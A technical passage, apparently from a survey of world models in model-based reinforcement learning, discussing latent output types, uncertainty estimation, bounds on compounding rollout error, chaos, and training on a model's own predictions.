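where p is the prior, q is the posterior, and sg means that training treats the enclosed term as fixed. L(dyn) moves the prior towards what the encoder found. L(rep), with a tenth of the weight, makes the encoder's output easier to predict. The floor of 1 nat switches a term off once it is small, so that training concentrates on reconstruction. A possible side effect, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that a predictable left-or-right event costs only 0.69 nats if the prior treats it as a coin toss. If everything else in the frame is predictable, L(dyn) gives the model no reason to learn the rule.

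This prior draws its 32 variables independently given h, which could produce impossible combinations, as in the 2018 model. Here, however, the encoder learns together with the predictor, and training with L(rep) favours a code in which independent draws do little harm. If one event controls two variables, the loss under the independent prior is 2 × 0.69 nats, compared with 0.69 if the encoder records the event in a single variable. V was trained before M, so it could not adapt in this way.

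The third Dreamer also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical variable. The paper gives numerical stability as the reason, because the mixture keeps the KL terms from spiking, but it also means that the policy always learns from noisy predictions. With 32 variables of 32 classes, each imagined step has a 27% chance that at least one variable takes a class other than the one the network predicts, even when the network is certain about all of them.

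Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, tested several of these choices separately. Their planner predicts latent codes without reconstructing observations. They varied whether the latent space was discrete or continuous, whether the loss was squared error or classification, and whether the model sampled its transitions during training. Models with discrete codes learned faster than those with continuous ones. A deterministic model with a classification loss performed worse than the one that sampled, so classification alone did not account for the rest of the gain.

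Continuous latents with random transitions, modeled with both a single Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians, sometimes sped up learning on the DeepMind Control Suite, the source of PlaNet's tasks, but did very badly on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The mixture, which is closest to the 2018 model's output, therefore had no general advantage here over a deterministic prediction.

The discrete codes probably didn't help by representing several futures. Scannell and colleagues found that random transitions helped even though their environments were deterministic. Their agent also plans with the probability-weighted average of the codes instead of sampling one, so sampling seems to have improved what the model learned rather than the futures the planner considered. In the coin example that average is 0, the impossible state. Averaging does no harm in their tasks, presumably because the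 codes are ordered and the predictions are rarely split between distant ones.

### Diffusion and flow

Diffusion and flow-matching models generate a sample by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. In flow matching, training mixes a real outcome y with Gaussian noise ε at a noise level σ between 0 and 1,

ỹ = (1 − σ) y + σ ε,

and the network v learns to predict the direction from outcome to noise:

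L = E ‖ v(ỹ, σ, h) − (ε − y) ‖²,

where h summarises the past and the action. To generate, the program starts at σ = 1 with pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps down to σ = 0.

The loss is the same squared error that failed on the coin toss, but here it applies at many noise levels. At σ = 1 the input contains no information about y, so the best prediction still corresponds to the average outcome, 0. At σ = 0.5, an input of 0.3 is more likely to have come from +1, and the average outcome given that input is 0.54. At σ = 0.2 the same input almost certainly came from +1, and the average is almost 1. Small differences in the starting noise therefore grow into a definite choice between +1 and −1 as the noise is removed. If the program takes only one large step from pure noise, it lands on 0 again, so this kind of model must evaluate the network several times to represent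 a choice.

*Valdi* (2026) replaces the deterministic transition in TD-MPC-family planners with diffusion in a compact latent space. Many video-like world models apply diffusion or flow to whole images. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), a study of robotic world models, argues that diffusion may capture several possible futures better than one-step regression, but calls this "a mitigation rather than a guarantee".

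*Beyond Visual Fidelity* (Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of categorical and continuous outputs. It combines each type of output with two ways of generating a frame, patch by patch or all patches together over several iterations, giving four models with similar backbones and the same training data. The test game resembles Pac-Man, on an 8 by 8 grid with three ghosts that move at random. Each patch of four cells has at most 7⁴ = 2,401 possible contents, so one token can encode it without loss. This separates the effect of the output type from the effect of the blur that tokens usually introduce. Earlier comparisons mixed the two.

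Because the rules are known, Parisot and colleagues could check whether a generated move was legal instead of comparing it with one recorded future. All four models learned the deterministic parts of the game (Pac-Man and the board) almost perfectly, and nearly all the difference between them came from the ghosts. In 64-step rollouts, the categorical models produced more fully legal games at every training budget, and the continuous models sometimes made characters disappear. The measure is strict because one illegal move disqualifies the rest of the rollout, so a model with 99% legal steps would complete only about 53% of its games.

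A model can produce legal games and still get the probabilities wrong. The categorical models produced the most legal games when they always chose the most probable token instead of sampling. On the coin toss, such a model would output +1 every time and never produce the other outcome, which occurs half the time. Sampling patch by patch from the categorical model best matched the true probabilities of the ghosts' positions. The continuous models sometimes matched them better than the categorical model that fills in patches over several iterations, even though the continuous models broke the rules more often. A policy trained among ghosts with one fixed habit could come to depend on that habit, so the simulator that produces the most legal games is not necessarily the best one for training.

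In a 3D maze, the categorical models again did better over long horizons with less training compute, and even tokens that lose visual detail remained competitive. Parisot and colleagues mention that an earlier comparison on driving scenes favoured continuous flow. Real video has far more visual detail than a grid game and fewer clearly distinct outcomes, so their result is strongest for environments built from discrete events.

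### Chance in the world and ignorance in the model

All these outputs can express uncertainty, but a wide distribution can have different causes. One is missing information. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, divide the variance of the next state s′, given an observation o and an action a, as

Var[s′ | o, a] = E[ Var(s′ | s, a) ] + Var[ E(s′ | s, a) ],

where both outer operations run over the states s that fit the observation. The first term is true chance, and the second comes from not knowing which state the environment is in. A better memory can shrink only the second.

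Barsainyan and colleagues added random events to Atari games and tested DreamerV3 and STORM, a transformer-based world model. In Breakout, where a ball could bounce off a block without destroying it, scores dropped to 15% of the baseline. In Bank Heist, the researchers repeated a single action for 1,000 steps with and without the random events. The random events raised the variance of the environment by about 300, and the variance of the models' predictions by 0.005 for DreamerV3 and 0.012 for STORM.

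Including a random variable in the transition evidently doesn't ensure that a model learns the right amount of randomness. But this result comes from one action in one game, and the variance over a long run includes ordinary change over time as well as chance. The paper's conclusion also describes the variance as underestimated "by 300×", although 300 is the difference between the variances, not their ratio.

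The other cause of uncertainty is a shortage of data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the system, from epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of the system's rules and would vanish with unlimited data. A network that outputs a distribution captures only aleatoric uncertainty. The variance it outputs is arbitrary for situations far from its training data, so it may be very small even where the network had no data to learn from.

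One approach uses an ensemble of five networks, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution. Each network trains on its own random sample of the recorded transitions, drawn with replacement and as large as the original set, so it misses about 37% of them and sees others more than once. The networks learn nearly the same function where data is plentiful, but their predictions tend to differ where it is scarce.

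Consider an ensemble of four networks and the coin toss again. If the networks have seen many fair tosses, each predicts mean 0 and variance 1. If instead the outcome follows a fixed rule that the recordings don't reveal, two networks might predict +1 and two −1, each with variance 0.01. The total variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means:

- fair coin: 1 + 0 = 1
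- unknown rule: 0.01 + 1 = 1.01.

A single network could output the same spread in both cases, but the ensemble separates them. Only the second calls for more data.

The distinction also affects rollouts. Suppose half of the networks predict that an object drifts by +1 at every step, and the others predict −1. If a rollout keeps the same network throughout, the object ends up at +10 or −10 after ten steps. If it picks a network at random at every step, the drifts partly cancel, and the final position averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Chua and colleagues describe both procedures. Keeping the same network represents ignorance better, because the real rule doesn't change from step to step.

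The PETS agent matched the final performance of model-free algorithms on several control tasks. On a simulated running task, it needed 1/8 as much data as one such algorithm and 1/125 as much as another. However, it received the simulator's state rather than images, and comparing whole agents doesn't isolate the ensemble's contribution.

Raising the temperature widens every prediction by the same factor, whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from a lack of data. This includes predictions about well-recorded situations where the model was already right. Where the model is wrongly confident, multiplying a tiny variance by 1.15 leaves it tiny. An ensemble adds variation mainly where there are few recordings, which is where a controller is most likely to find errors it can exploit. If a controller finds a way to extinguish fireballs in one network, the same actions are less likely to work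 in all five.

Wellmer and Kwok's racing results fit this account, since switching off different parts of M at every step helped C far more than adding noise to the latent vectors did. But copies of one network with random parts switched off are only a rough substitute for separately trained networks, and even a real ensemble doesn't protect against a mistake that all its members make. If no recorded Doom game lasted 1,000 steps, every network has to extrapolate to predict what happens that late in a game, and their predictions won't necessarily differ.

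## Theory of how prediction error grows with the horizon

When M replaces the Doom game, it may have to run for 2,100 steps on its own output. Whether a small error shrinks or grows over such a rollout depends on the dynamics. Marbles released anywhere in a bowl end up at the bottom, so an error in the starting position disappears. But if a marble starts on a ridge, moving it a millimetre to the left can send it into a different valley.

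### The basic bound

The Lipschitz constant measures how much the dynamics can amplify an error. Let f be the environment's true transition function, so that s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)). Its Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖f(s, a) − f(s′, a)‖ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

holds for every action a and every pair of states s and s′, where ‖·‖ is a distance. L is therefore the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two states.

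Suppose a learned model f̂ starts from the true state, receives the same actions as the environment, and never makes an error larger than ε in one step. Write ŝ(k) for the predicted state after k steps and e(k) for its distance from the true state s(k). Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, compare both states with a third one, f(ŝ(k), a(k)), which is where the real environment would go from the model's mistaken position:

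e(k+1) ≤ ‖f̂(ŝ(k), a(k)) − f(ŝ(k), a(k))‖ + ‖f(ŝ(k), a(k)) − f(s(k), a(k))‖ ≤ ε + L e(k).

The first term is the new error and the second is the old error after one more step of the dynamics. Since e(0) = 0, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. After K steps,

e(K) ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

When L is not 1, the sum in brackets equals (L^K − 1)/(L − 1). For ε = 0.01 the bound is:

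| Steps K | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

After ten steps the three cases are still close together, so a short test may not reveal which of them a model is in.

How much a more accurate model helps also depends on L. At L = 0.9, reducing ε tenfold lowers the ceiling on the error from 0.1 to 0.01. At L = 1, the same reduction lets the model run ten times as long before the bound reaches a given size. At L = 1.1, the bound reaches 1 after about 25 steps for ε = 0.01, 48 steps for ε = 0.001 and 72 steps for ε = 0.0001. Once the error is growing exponentially, each tenfold reduction in ε adds only about 24 steps (ln 10 / ln 1.1).

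*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves the same result with L as the Lipschitz constant of the learned model instead of the environment. The version with the environment's constant requires ε to hold at the states that the model's own rollout visits, an assumption that *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states explicitly. The version with the model's constant uses the one-step error only along the true trajectory, where teacher forcing measures it. But a network's Lipschitz constant can be much larger than the environment's, because ordinary training does not stop the network from changing steeply between recorded states.

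### Random transitions

When transitions are random, the model and the environment both produce distributions, so the bound requires a distance between distributions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

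Suppose the environment adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, and the model adds or subtracts 1.1 with equal probability. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. The total variation distance, which measures how much probability the distributions place on different outcomes, is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1, which better reflects how small the model's error is. It would be 0 if the model's distribution matched the environment's exactly.

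Suppose that for every state and action, the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state is at most Δ. Asadi and colleagues prove that after n steps of a fixed action sequence, the distance is at most

Δ (1 + K̄ + K̄² + … + K̄^(n−1)),

where K̄ is the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants. The theorem covers models whose random transitions amount to picking one of several deterministic functions, without regard to the current state, and applying it. The model's constant is then the largest one among those functions.

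This bound can be pessimistic. In a grid world where the agent sometimes slips sideways, the constant is 2, because an obstacle can stop an agent in one square while an agent in the neighbouring square moves away. After ten steps the bound is 1,023 Δ, even though an obstacle can hardly separate the same two positions at every step.

### From prediction error to value error

A policy's value is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

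Asadi and colleagues also bound the difference between a policy's value in the environment, V, and in the model, V̂. They assume that the agent's behaviour is fixed, that the reward depends only on the state, and that it changes by at most K_R per unit of distance. If γK̄ is below 1,

|V − V̂| ≤ γ K_R Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK̄)).

For K̄ = 1 the denominator is (1 − γ)², so the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon. This is because the state error grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the value sums the effects of that error over the whole horizon. With K_R = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. If γK̄ reaches 1, errors grow at least as fast as discounting shrinks them, and the bound becomes infinite. At γ = 0.99 this happens when K̄ is only 1.0101.

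For environments with a finite number of states, the standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward, and let ε_T be the largest total error in the next-state probabilities, obtained by adding up the absolute differences. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma as

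|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2 (1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99, perfect reward predictions and ε_T = 0.1, the bound is 495. No value in this environment can exceed 100, so the bound is useless. The usual proof charges the model for misplacing another 5% of the probability at every step, without regard to how much it has already misplaced, and the total soon exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. This leads to

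|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

or 83 in the same example. For very small errors the two formulas nearly agree. At ε_T = 0.001 they give 4.95 and 4.72.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no smaller bound is possible under these assumptions. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but in the model it has a small probability at every step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. A model of Doom that gave the agent a false 0.1% chance of dying on each frame would make this kind of error.

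In practice, nobody knows the largest error over all states and actions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point this out and give a second version of the lemma, in which ε_m is the model's average KL error on the recorded data and ε_π is the largest KL divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the data. With R as the maximum reward,

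|V − V̂| ≤ √2 R γ √ε_m / (1 − γ)² + 2√2 R √ε_π / (1 − γ)².

The second term remains even if the model is perfect on its data, because a different policy can reach states that the data doesn't cover, as the controller that made fireballs vanish did. But the bound is too loose to show how different a policy can safely be. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and a policy divergence of only 0.0001, the second term alone is 283, again more than the maximum value of 100.

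Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, also replace maximum errors with averages, but their bound still grows with the square of the effective horizon. Other researchers have proved bounds that grow only linearly with the effective horizon, but these contain the Lipschitz constant of the value function, which can also grow in proportion to the horizon. This constant can be very large, because a slight push to a robot's leg may determine whether the robot falls and collects poor rewards from then on.

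### Why real errors can be much smaller

The bounds limit how large the error can become but do not predict its size, so a model with a worse bound may still be more accurate.

One reason the bound can exceed the actual error is that errors at different steps can cancel. Suppose L = 1 and two models are each off by ε = 0.01 at every step. If the first model's errors all point the same way, its prediction is off by 1 after 100 steps, which is the most the bound allows. If the second model's errors are +0.01 or −0.01 at random, its typical error after 100 steps is 0.01 × √100 = 0.1.

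The Lipschitz constant L can also be misleading because it describes the worst single step. Take a system of two numbers in which each step replaces x with 0.5x + 10v and v with 0.5v. An error of 1 in v causes an error of 10 in x one step later, so L is slightly more than 10, and the bound for ten steps, L^10, allows an error to grow more than ten billion times. But each step halves both v and the old value of x, so no error can keep growing, and after ten steps the error in x is only about 0.2.

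The size of the latent space also limits the error. If all latent vectors lie within a distance of 10 of one another, the error cannot exceed 10, and a bound of 1,378 means only that the prediction may be unrelated to the true state.

In games and robotics, a small difference in state can have an abrupt effect. For example, a slight change in a fireball's path can determine whether it kills the agent. Because the outcome jumps, no finite Lipschitz constant L exists and the basic bound doesn't apply. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such discontinuities, along with physical contact and hidden information, among the reasons that long open-loop rollouts remain brittle.

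### Accurate on recordings, inaccurate on its own output

The basic derivation takes ε as given, but teacher forcing measures it only on recorded inputs. Li and colleagues argue that in a rollout, small errors push the model's inputs steadily further from its training data. Each step can then add a larger error, in addition to whatever the dynamics do to earlier errors.

For example, suppose L = 1 and the model errs by 0.01 per step while its input is less than 0.05 from the true state, but by 0.1 per step otherwise. After five steps the prediction is off by 0.05. The remaining 95 steps can each add 0.1, for a total error of 9.55 after 100 steps. With ε = 0.01, as measured on recordings, the formula would give an error of at most 1.

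The hidden state of a recurrent model such as M can drift too. It summarises earlier latent vectors, which in a rollout are predictions that the network processes as if they were observations.

The mismatch isn't always harmful, because a model can generalise well to slightly wrong inputs, and V's sampling noise exposed M to some of them during training. Only measurement can determine how quickly the one-step error rises as inputs move away from the training data.

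### Unequal effects on the endpoint

The usual training loss gives every recorded transition the same weight. Li and colleagues point out that transitions do not have the same effect on a prediction K steps ahead. To see why, let θ stand for the model's parameters and let J(j) be its Jacobian at step j, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in state ŝ(j) changes the next state. By the chain rule,

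∂ŝ(K)/∂θ = Σₖ [ J(K−1) J(K−2) … J(k+1) ] · ∂f̂(ŝ(k), a(k))/∂θ, with k from 0 to K − 1.

The last factor describes how a change in the parameters alters the transition at step k. The product of Jacobians in brackets carries that effect through the later steps to the endpoint. The last transition has no later steps, so its product is 1.

If every Jacobian is the number 1.1, the first of 100 transitions affects the endpoint about 12,500 times (1.1^99) as strongly as the last. If every Jacobian is 0.9, the first has about 1/34,000 of the effect of the last. The one-step loss does not include this product of Jacobians. Li and colleagues conclude that the gradient of this loss points in the wrong direction for long predictions, and that the mismatch worsens as the horizon grows.

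The argument is correct for a single rollout, but part of the effect disappears when rollouts can start anywhere in a recording. A transition in the middle then comes early in some rollouts and late in others, so its position is no reason to give it more weight. Some situations still matter more than others. An error just before a car starts to skid matters more than one on a straight road because the dynamics magnify it afterwards. The weighting matters only if the model can't fit all transitions well, so that improving some predictions makes others worse.

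One remedy is to run the model for K steps during training and apply the loss to the endpoint. This gives the gradient the right weights, but backpropagation has to compute the same products of Jacobians. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) traces the well-known problem of vanishing and exploding gradients to such long products. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, almost none of it gets from step 100 back to step 1, so the network can't learn that early inputs matter. If each step multiplies it by 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold over the same distance, and one update can ruin the parameters. Memory use also rises with K, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every step.

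An LSTM reduces the first problem, because a gate value close to 1 for an entry of its cell vector keeps the corresponding factor close to 1. Growth can still occur elsewhere in the network.

### Chaos

Even a model with no error at all can fail to predict the future if it starts from a slightly wrong state. In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially while remaining within a bounded region, and they never settle into a repeating cycle. The Lyapunov exponent measures the rate of separation. If δ(t) is the gap at time t between two trajectories that start extremely close together,

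λ = lim (1/t) ln( ‖δ(t)‖ / ‖δ(0)‖ ),

where the initial gap shrinks to zero and then t goes to infinity. A system has one exponent for each direction in its state space, and the largest determines how fast most small errors grow. Unlike L, which describes the worst single step, λ is a long-run average.

The logistic map, s(t+1) = m s(t)(1 − s(t)), is a simple example. For m = 4 its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so small errors double at each step on average. An initial error of 10⁻⁶ grows to the size of the whole range from 0 to 1 after about 20 steps, and an error of 10⁻¹² does so after about 40, so measuring the starting point a million times more precisely adds only about 20 steps. With any finite accuracy, predictions eventually become useless, and the number of useful steps grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy.

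The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is better understood as a unit of time than as a limit on prediction. Errors grow by a factor of only about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time, so a forecast with a very precise initial state can stay useful for many Lyapunov times. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, instead describe it as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless.

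Chaos also makes a recurrent network harder to train. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) proves that when a network settles into a stable fixed point or a repeating cycle, its loss gradients stay bounded however long the sequence is. When the network's dynamics are chaotic, the gradients diverge from almost every starting point that leads to the chaotic behaviour. This holds for LSTMs as well as simpler recurrent networks. The gradient formula contains the same product of Jacobians that defines the Lyapunov exponent λ, so the gradients grow exponentially with sequence length when λ is positive.

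A better architecture can't avoid this, because a network that reproduces a chaotic system must be chaotic itself, as *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) explains. A network constrained so that it can't be chaotic will fit chaotic data badly. Without that constraint, the gradients have to be cut off. Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest doing this by resetting the network to the observed state during training about every ln 2/λ, the time in which an error doubles.

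The simulated robots used to test world models can be chaotic too. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the Lyapunov exponents of seven control tasks. With no actions, the largest exponent was zero in every task. Under trained policies, it was positive in all the walker and cheetah tasks. In one example, shifting the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start led to a clearly different trajectory after 50 steps. Whether an error grows therefore depends on the policy as well as the environment. On the simpler cart-pole tasks, two standard algorithms without world models learned policies with negative exponents, while DreamerV3's policies had slightly positive ones.

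Young and Pugeault also cite a proof that, even when the dynamics and rewards are smooth, a policy's total reward varies smoothly with its parameters only if λ < −ln γ. This is the same condition as γK̄ < 1, with the worst-case factor K̄ replaced by the long-run factor e^λ. At γ = 0.99, λ must be below about 0.01 per step. Above that limit, the total reward can be jagged at every scale, and a search that follows its gradient may make little progress.

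### The exact path and its statistics

A model can predict how a chaotic system behaves over the long run even if it can't predict the system's exact path. Under the logistic map with m = 4, almost every starting point gives a sequence with about 20% of its values below 0.1. A model could get this fraction right and still predict the wrong value at step 100.

A policy that learns inside a model may mainly need the model to get the statistics right. In Doom, simulated fireballs don't have to land where they would have in one particular game, but they have to appear about as often, fly about as fast and respond to the agent in the same way as in the real game. A planner that compares specific actions from the current state needs the model to predict the right path, but only as far as the planner looks ahead, and new observations keep correcting the prediction.

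A low one-step error doesn't guarantee correct statistics either. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks on the Lorenz system, a simplified three-equation model of atmospheric convection. An ordinary network learned the equations of motion with a relative test error below 5%, yet over long runs it could trace paths that the real system almost never takes. The Wasserstein distance between its long-run distribution and the true one was 19.0, and fell to 0.68 when the training loss also penalised errors in the Jacobian. The same penalty reduced the distance by factors of about 8 and 9 for two other architectures.

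Shadowing helps explain how a model's long rollouts can be realistic even though none matches the future of its own starting point. In an idealised class of chaotic systems, if a model is close to the true dynamics in both its values and its derivatives, then for every true path the model has a path that starts at a slightly different point and stays near the true path forever. Shadowing alone does not guarantee realistic rollouts, because the path that stays close could be one that the model rarely takes.

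The remedy is hard to transfer to games. Park and colleagues knew the Lorenz equations and could calculate the true Jacobians, but recordings of play show only what followed the actions the agent took. Estimating a Jacobian from them would require several recordings that start from almost the same state.

### When contraction keeps the error bounded

If L is below 1, the dynamics contract, meaning that every step brings any two states closer together. The sum in the basic bound then never exceeds 1/(1 − L), so the error stays below ε/(1 − L) however long the rollout. At L = 0.9, an error shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 22 steps. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) also distinguishes contracting from non-contracting dynamics in learned latent models. Friction makes many physical systems contract, and a policy can do the same by steering a system back towards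 one position.

When the policy reacts to predicted states, its own sensitivity enters the calculation. A wrong state leads to a wrong action, which shifts the next state further. In simplified form, the combined constant is

η = L_s + L_a L_π,

where L_s and L_a measure how strongly the next state responds to the current state and the action, and L_π measures how strongly the action responds to the state. (This adds the worst cases together, so it gives no credit for actions that correct errors.) Fan and Ramadge prove that the value error is under control if γη < 1. They show that for an object obeying the ordinary laws of motion, η gets close to 1 when the time step is short, and conclude that short steps help.

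That conclusion holds for a fixed γ. But if each step covers half as much time, an agent needs twice as many steps to look the same number of seconds ahead, so γ must be closer to 1. Measured per second, errors then grow as fast relative to discounting as before, so shorter steps may not help. Keeping the model's rollouts short and starting them from real states is more dependable. Fan and Ramadge prove that this replaces one of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) in the model-error term with 1/(1 − β), where β is a smaller discount factor used inside the model.

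Contraction erases real differences along with errors. Like the untrained recurrent unit that measured the car's speed, a fully contracting model would soon lose information about a sign the agent has passed. A useful world model therefore can't contract in every direction, because it has to preserve information the agent will need later and amplify small differences where the environment does.

Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured how much learned models amplify differences in practice. They ran a model for 20 steps from pairs of latent vectors and divided the final distance between the two by the initial distance. On videos of drifting handwritten digits, the 95th percentile of this ratio was 4.96 for an ordinary model, or growth of about 8% per step. Adding a training loss on predictions up to 20 steps ahead reduced the 95th percentile to 1.01 and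 halved the 20-step prediction error.

However, contraction doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The error was just as low at weaker settings of the new loss, where no run had a figure below 1. In CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole upright on a cart, the 20-step error also fell while the figure stayed at about 3. A figure above 1 is reasonable for this task, since a small tilt of an upright pole grows.

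## Experiments on step-by-step prediction over long horizons

The Lipschitz bound gives an upper limit on the error, but finding out how errors grow in practice requires experiments. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained ordinary one-step models and varied the system, its noise, the number of state variables, the data and the type of model to find out which affects error growth most.

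### How error grows in practice

Their main test system has a state of three numbers and follows

s(t+1) = A s(t) + B a(t) + ω(t),

with random actions a and a random disturbance ω of at most 0.01. The matrix A has the same number ρ in all three places on its diagonal, zeros below it, and random numbers between −1 and 1 above it. In the long run, ρ (the system's pole) sets the factor by which each step multiplies an error. The numbers above the diagonal can still enlarge an error for a few steps when ρ is below 1.

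Lambert and colleagues trained each model on 100 trajectories. To test it, they gave it the true first state and the recorded actions from other trajectories, fed its predictions back in as input, and measured the squared error at every step. When ρ was well below 1, the error soon settled at a steady level, and the error curves were nearly the same for all values below 0.25. As ρ approached 1, accuracy fell quickly. Above 1, the error grew too fast to plot.

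A flat error curve can mean that the prediction contains no more information than the long-run average. Lambert and colleagues drew a new B for every trajectory, so no model could learn what an action would do. When they set B to zero, the error fell about a hundredfold. With B unknown and ρ below 1, the influence of the starting state fades, and the best available prediction approaches the long-run average, which is zero. Always predicting zero did about as well as the neural network on this system, though it would be useless for control. Lambert and colleagues add that in most of their cases the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

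Stronger disturbances raised the error but did not make it grow faster from step to step. Going from 3 to 81 state variables made the error grow rapidly, mainly because a larger random matrix A amplifies more. When Lambert and colleagues capped the magnitude of A, the extra variables raised the error without speeding up its growth.

No type of model was best on all the simulated tasks, which included a pole on a cart, a robot arm and a quadrotor. The ranking of single networks, ensembles and simpler baselines changed from task to task. On the arm, the choice of state variables helped more than the choice of model. A joint's angle jumps from 2π to 0 when the joint completes a turn. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine removed this jump and clearly improved the predictions, even though it increased the state from 10 numbers to 15.

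Lambert and colleagues also used recordings of a real 27-gram quadrotor. Models trained on data with a lower control frequency predicted more accurately over the same number of steps, even though those steps covered more time. This is some evidence that shorter time steps don't make long predictions easier.

They conclude that the system's own dynamics affect the error more than any choice about the model. This is convincing for one-step models, since moving ρ towards 1 changed the curves more than anything else they tried. But they trained all their networks on single steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much a different training procedure could help.

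### Training a model on its own predictions

*Recurrent Environment Simulators* (Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues, 2017) kept step-by-step prediction but changed the training. Its model is an LSTM with an image encoder and decoder, trained to predict the next frame of an Atari game by minimising squared error. For each of ten games, the model learned from five million frames recorded while a trained agent played, with 20% of its actions chosen at random.

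In every training sequence, the model received ten real frames and then predicted 15 more. At each of those 15 steps, its next input could be the real frame, as in teacher forcing, or the frame it had just predicted. Chiappa and colleagues compared eight schedules for choosing between the two. One used only real frames, and another used only the model's own predictions from the start of training. Three used predictions for the last 5, 7 or 10 steps, and one used them at every other step. The remaining two began with real frames and introduced predictions as training went on.

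The experiments measured the error 5, 10 and 100 steps ahead, averaged over 10,000 test sequences. Models that ran on their own predictions for more consecutive steps in training generally had lower error at 100 steps, and training on predictions alone gave the lowest. Alternating between real and predicted frames gave worse long-range accuracy than seven predicted frames in a row, although the share of predicted frames was the same. With alternation, the model never predicts more than two steps ahead before a real frame corrects it.

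In the generated videos of Seaquest, where a submarine hunts among fish, the model trained on real frames soon lost the existing fish and never produced new ones. In Qbert, only the background was left after a few steps. Training on predictions alone made new fish appear in Seaquest, mostly in the right places, but they were blurrier.

In most games, the drawbacks were this loss of sharpness and either a higher short-range error or slower progress in reducing it. Chiappa and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a network that must predict the next 15 frames roughly right uses less of its capacity on the exact appearance of the next one. In Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Qbert and Space Invaders, the drawbacks were too great, and schedules that mixed real and predicted frames worked better.

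Longer training rollouts helped up to a point. Memory limits prevented the gradient from reaching back more than 20 steps. For longer rollouts, Chiappa and colleagues therefore joined segments of 15 steps, passing the network's state from one segment to the next but not the gradient. Training with two segments improved long-range accuracy, but with five, some predictions faded, and the ball in Pong could suddenly change its motion.

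In River Raid, training with two segments let the model keep predicting correctly after the player lost a jet. The improvement could have come from the longer history, so Chiappa and colleagues also trained a model on 25 real frames followed by a single segment, which gives the same total history. That model improved less, so training on longer predictions evidently helped in its own right.

People also played Pong, Breakout and Freeway inside the models. They could play longer in models trained with the mixed schedules than in those trained on predictions alone, which were more fragile in situations that the recorded agent had not reached. Training a controller in such a model could run into the same problem, because the search for a policy also tries behaviour that differs from the recorded agent's.

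### The disagreement with scheduled sampling

Two years earlier, Bengio and colleagues had proposed scheduled sampling, which randomly chooses at each training step whether to give the network the true previous item or its own prediction. The probability of using a prediction starts near zero and rises during training, because early predictions are poor and would mislead the network. Bengio and colleagues got poor results when they used only predictions, whereas Chiappa and colleagues got their best long-range accuracy that way.

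Chiappa and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that Bengio and colleagues worked with discrete outputs, such as words, where one wrong item can spoil everything after it, while a slightly blurred game frame still contains most of the information needed to predict the next one. The second is that Chiappa and colleagues' method passes the gradient back through the predicted frames, so training can adjust an early prediction to improve later ones. Scheduled sampling can't do this because it treats each prediction as a fixed input.

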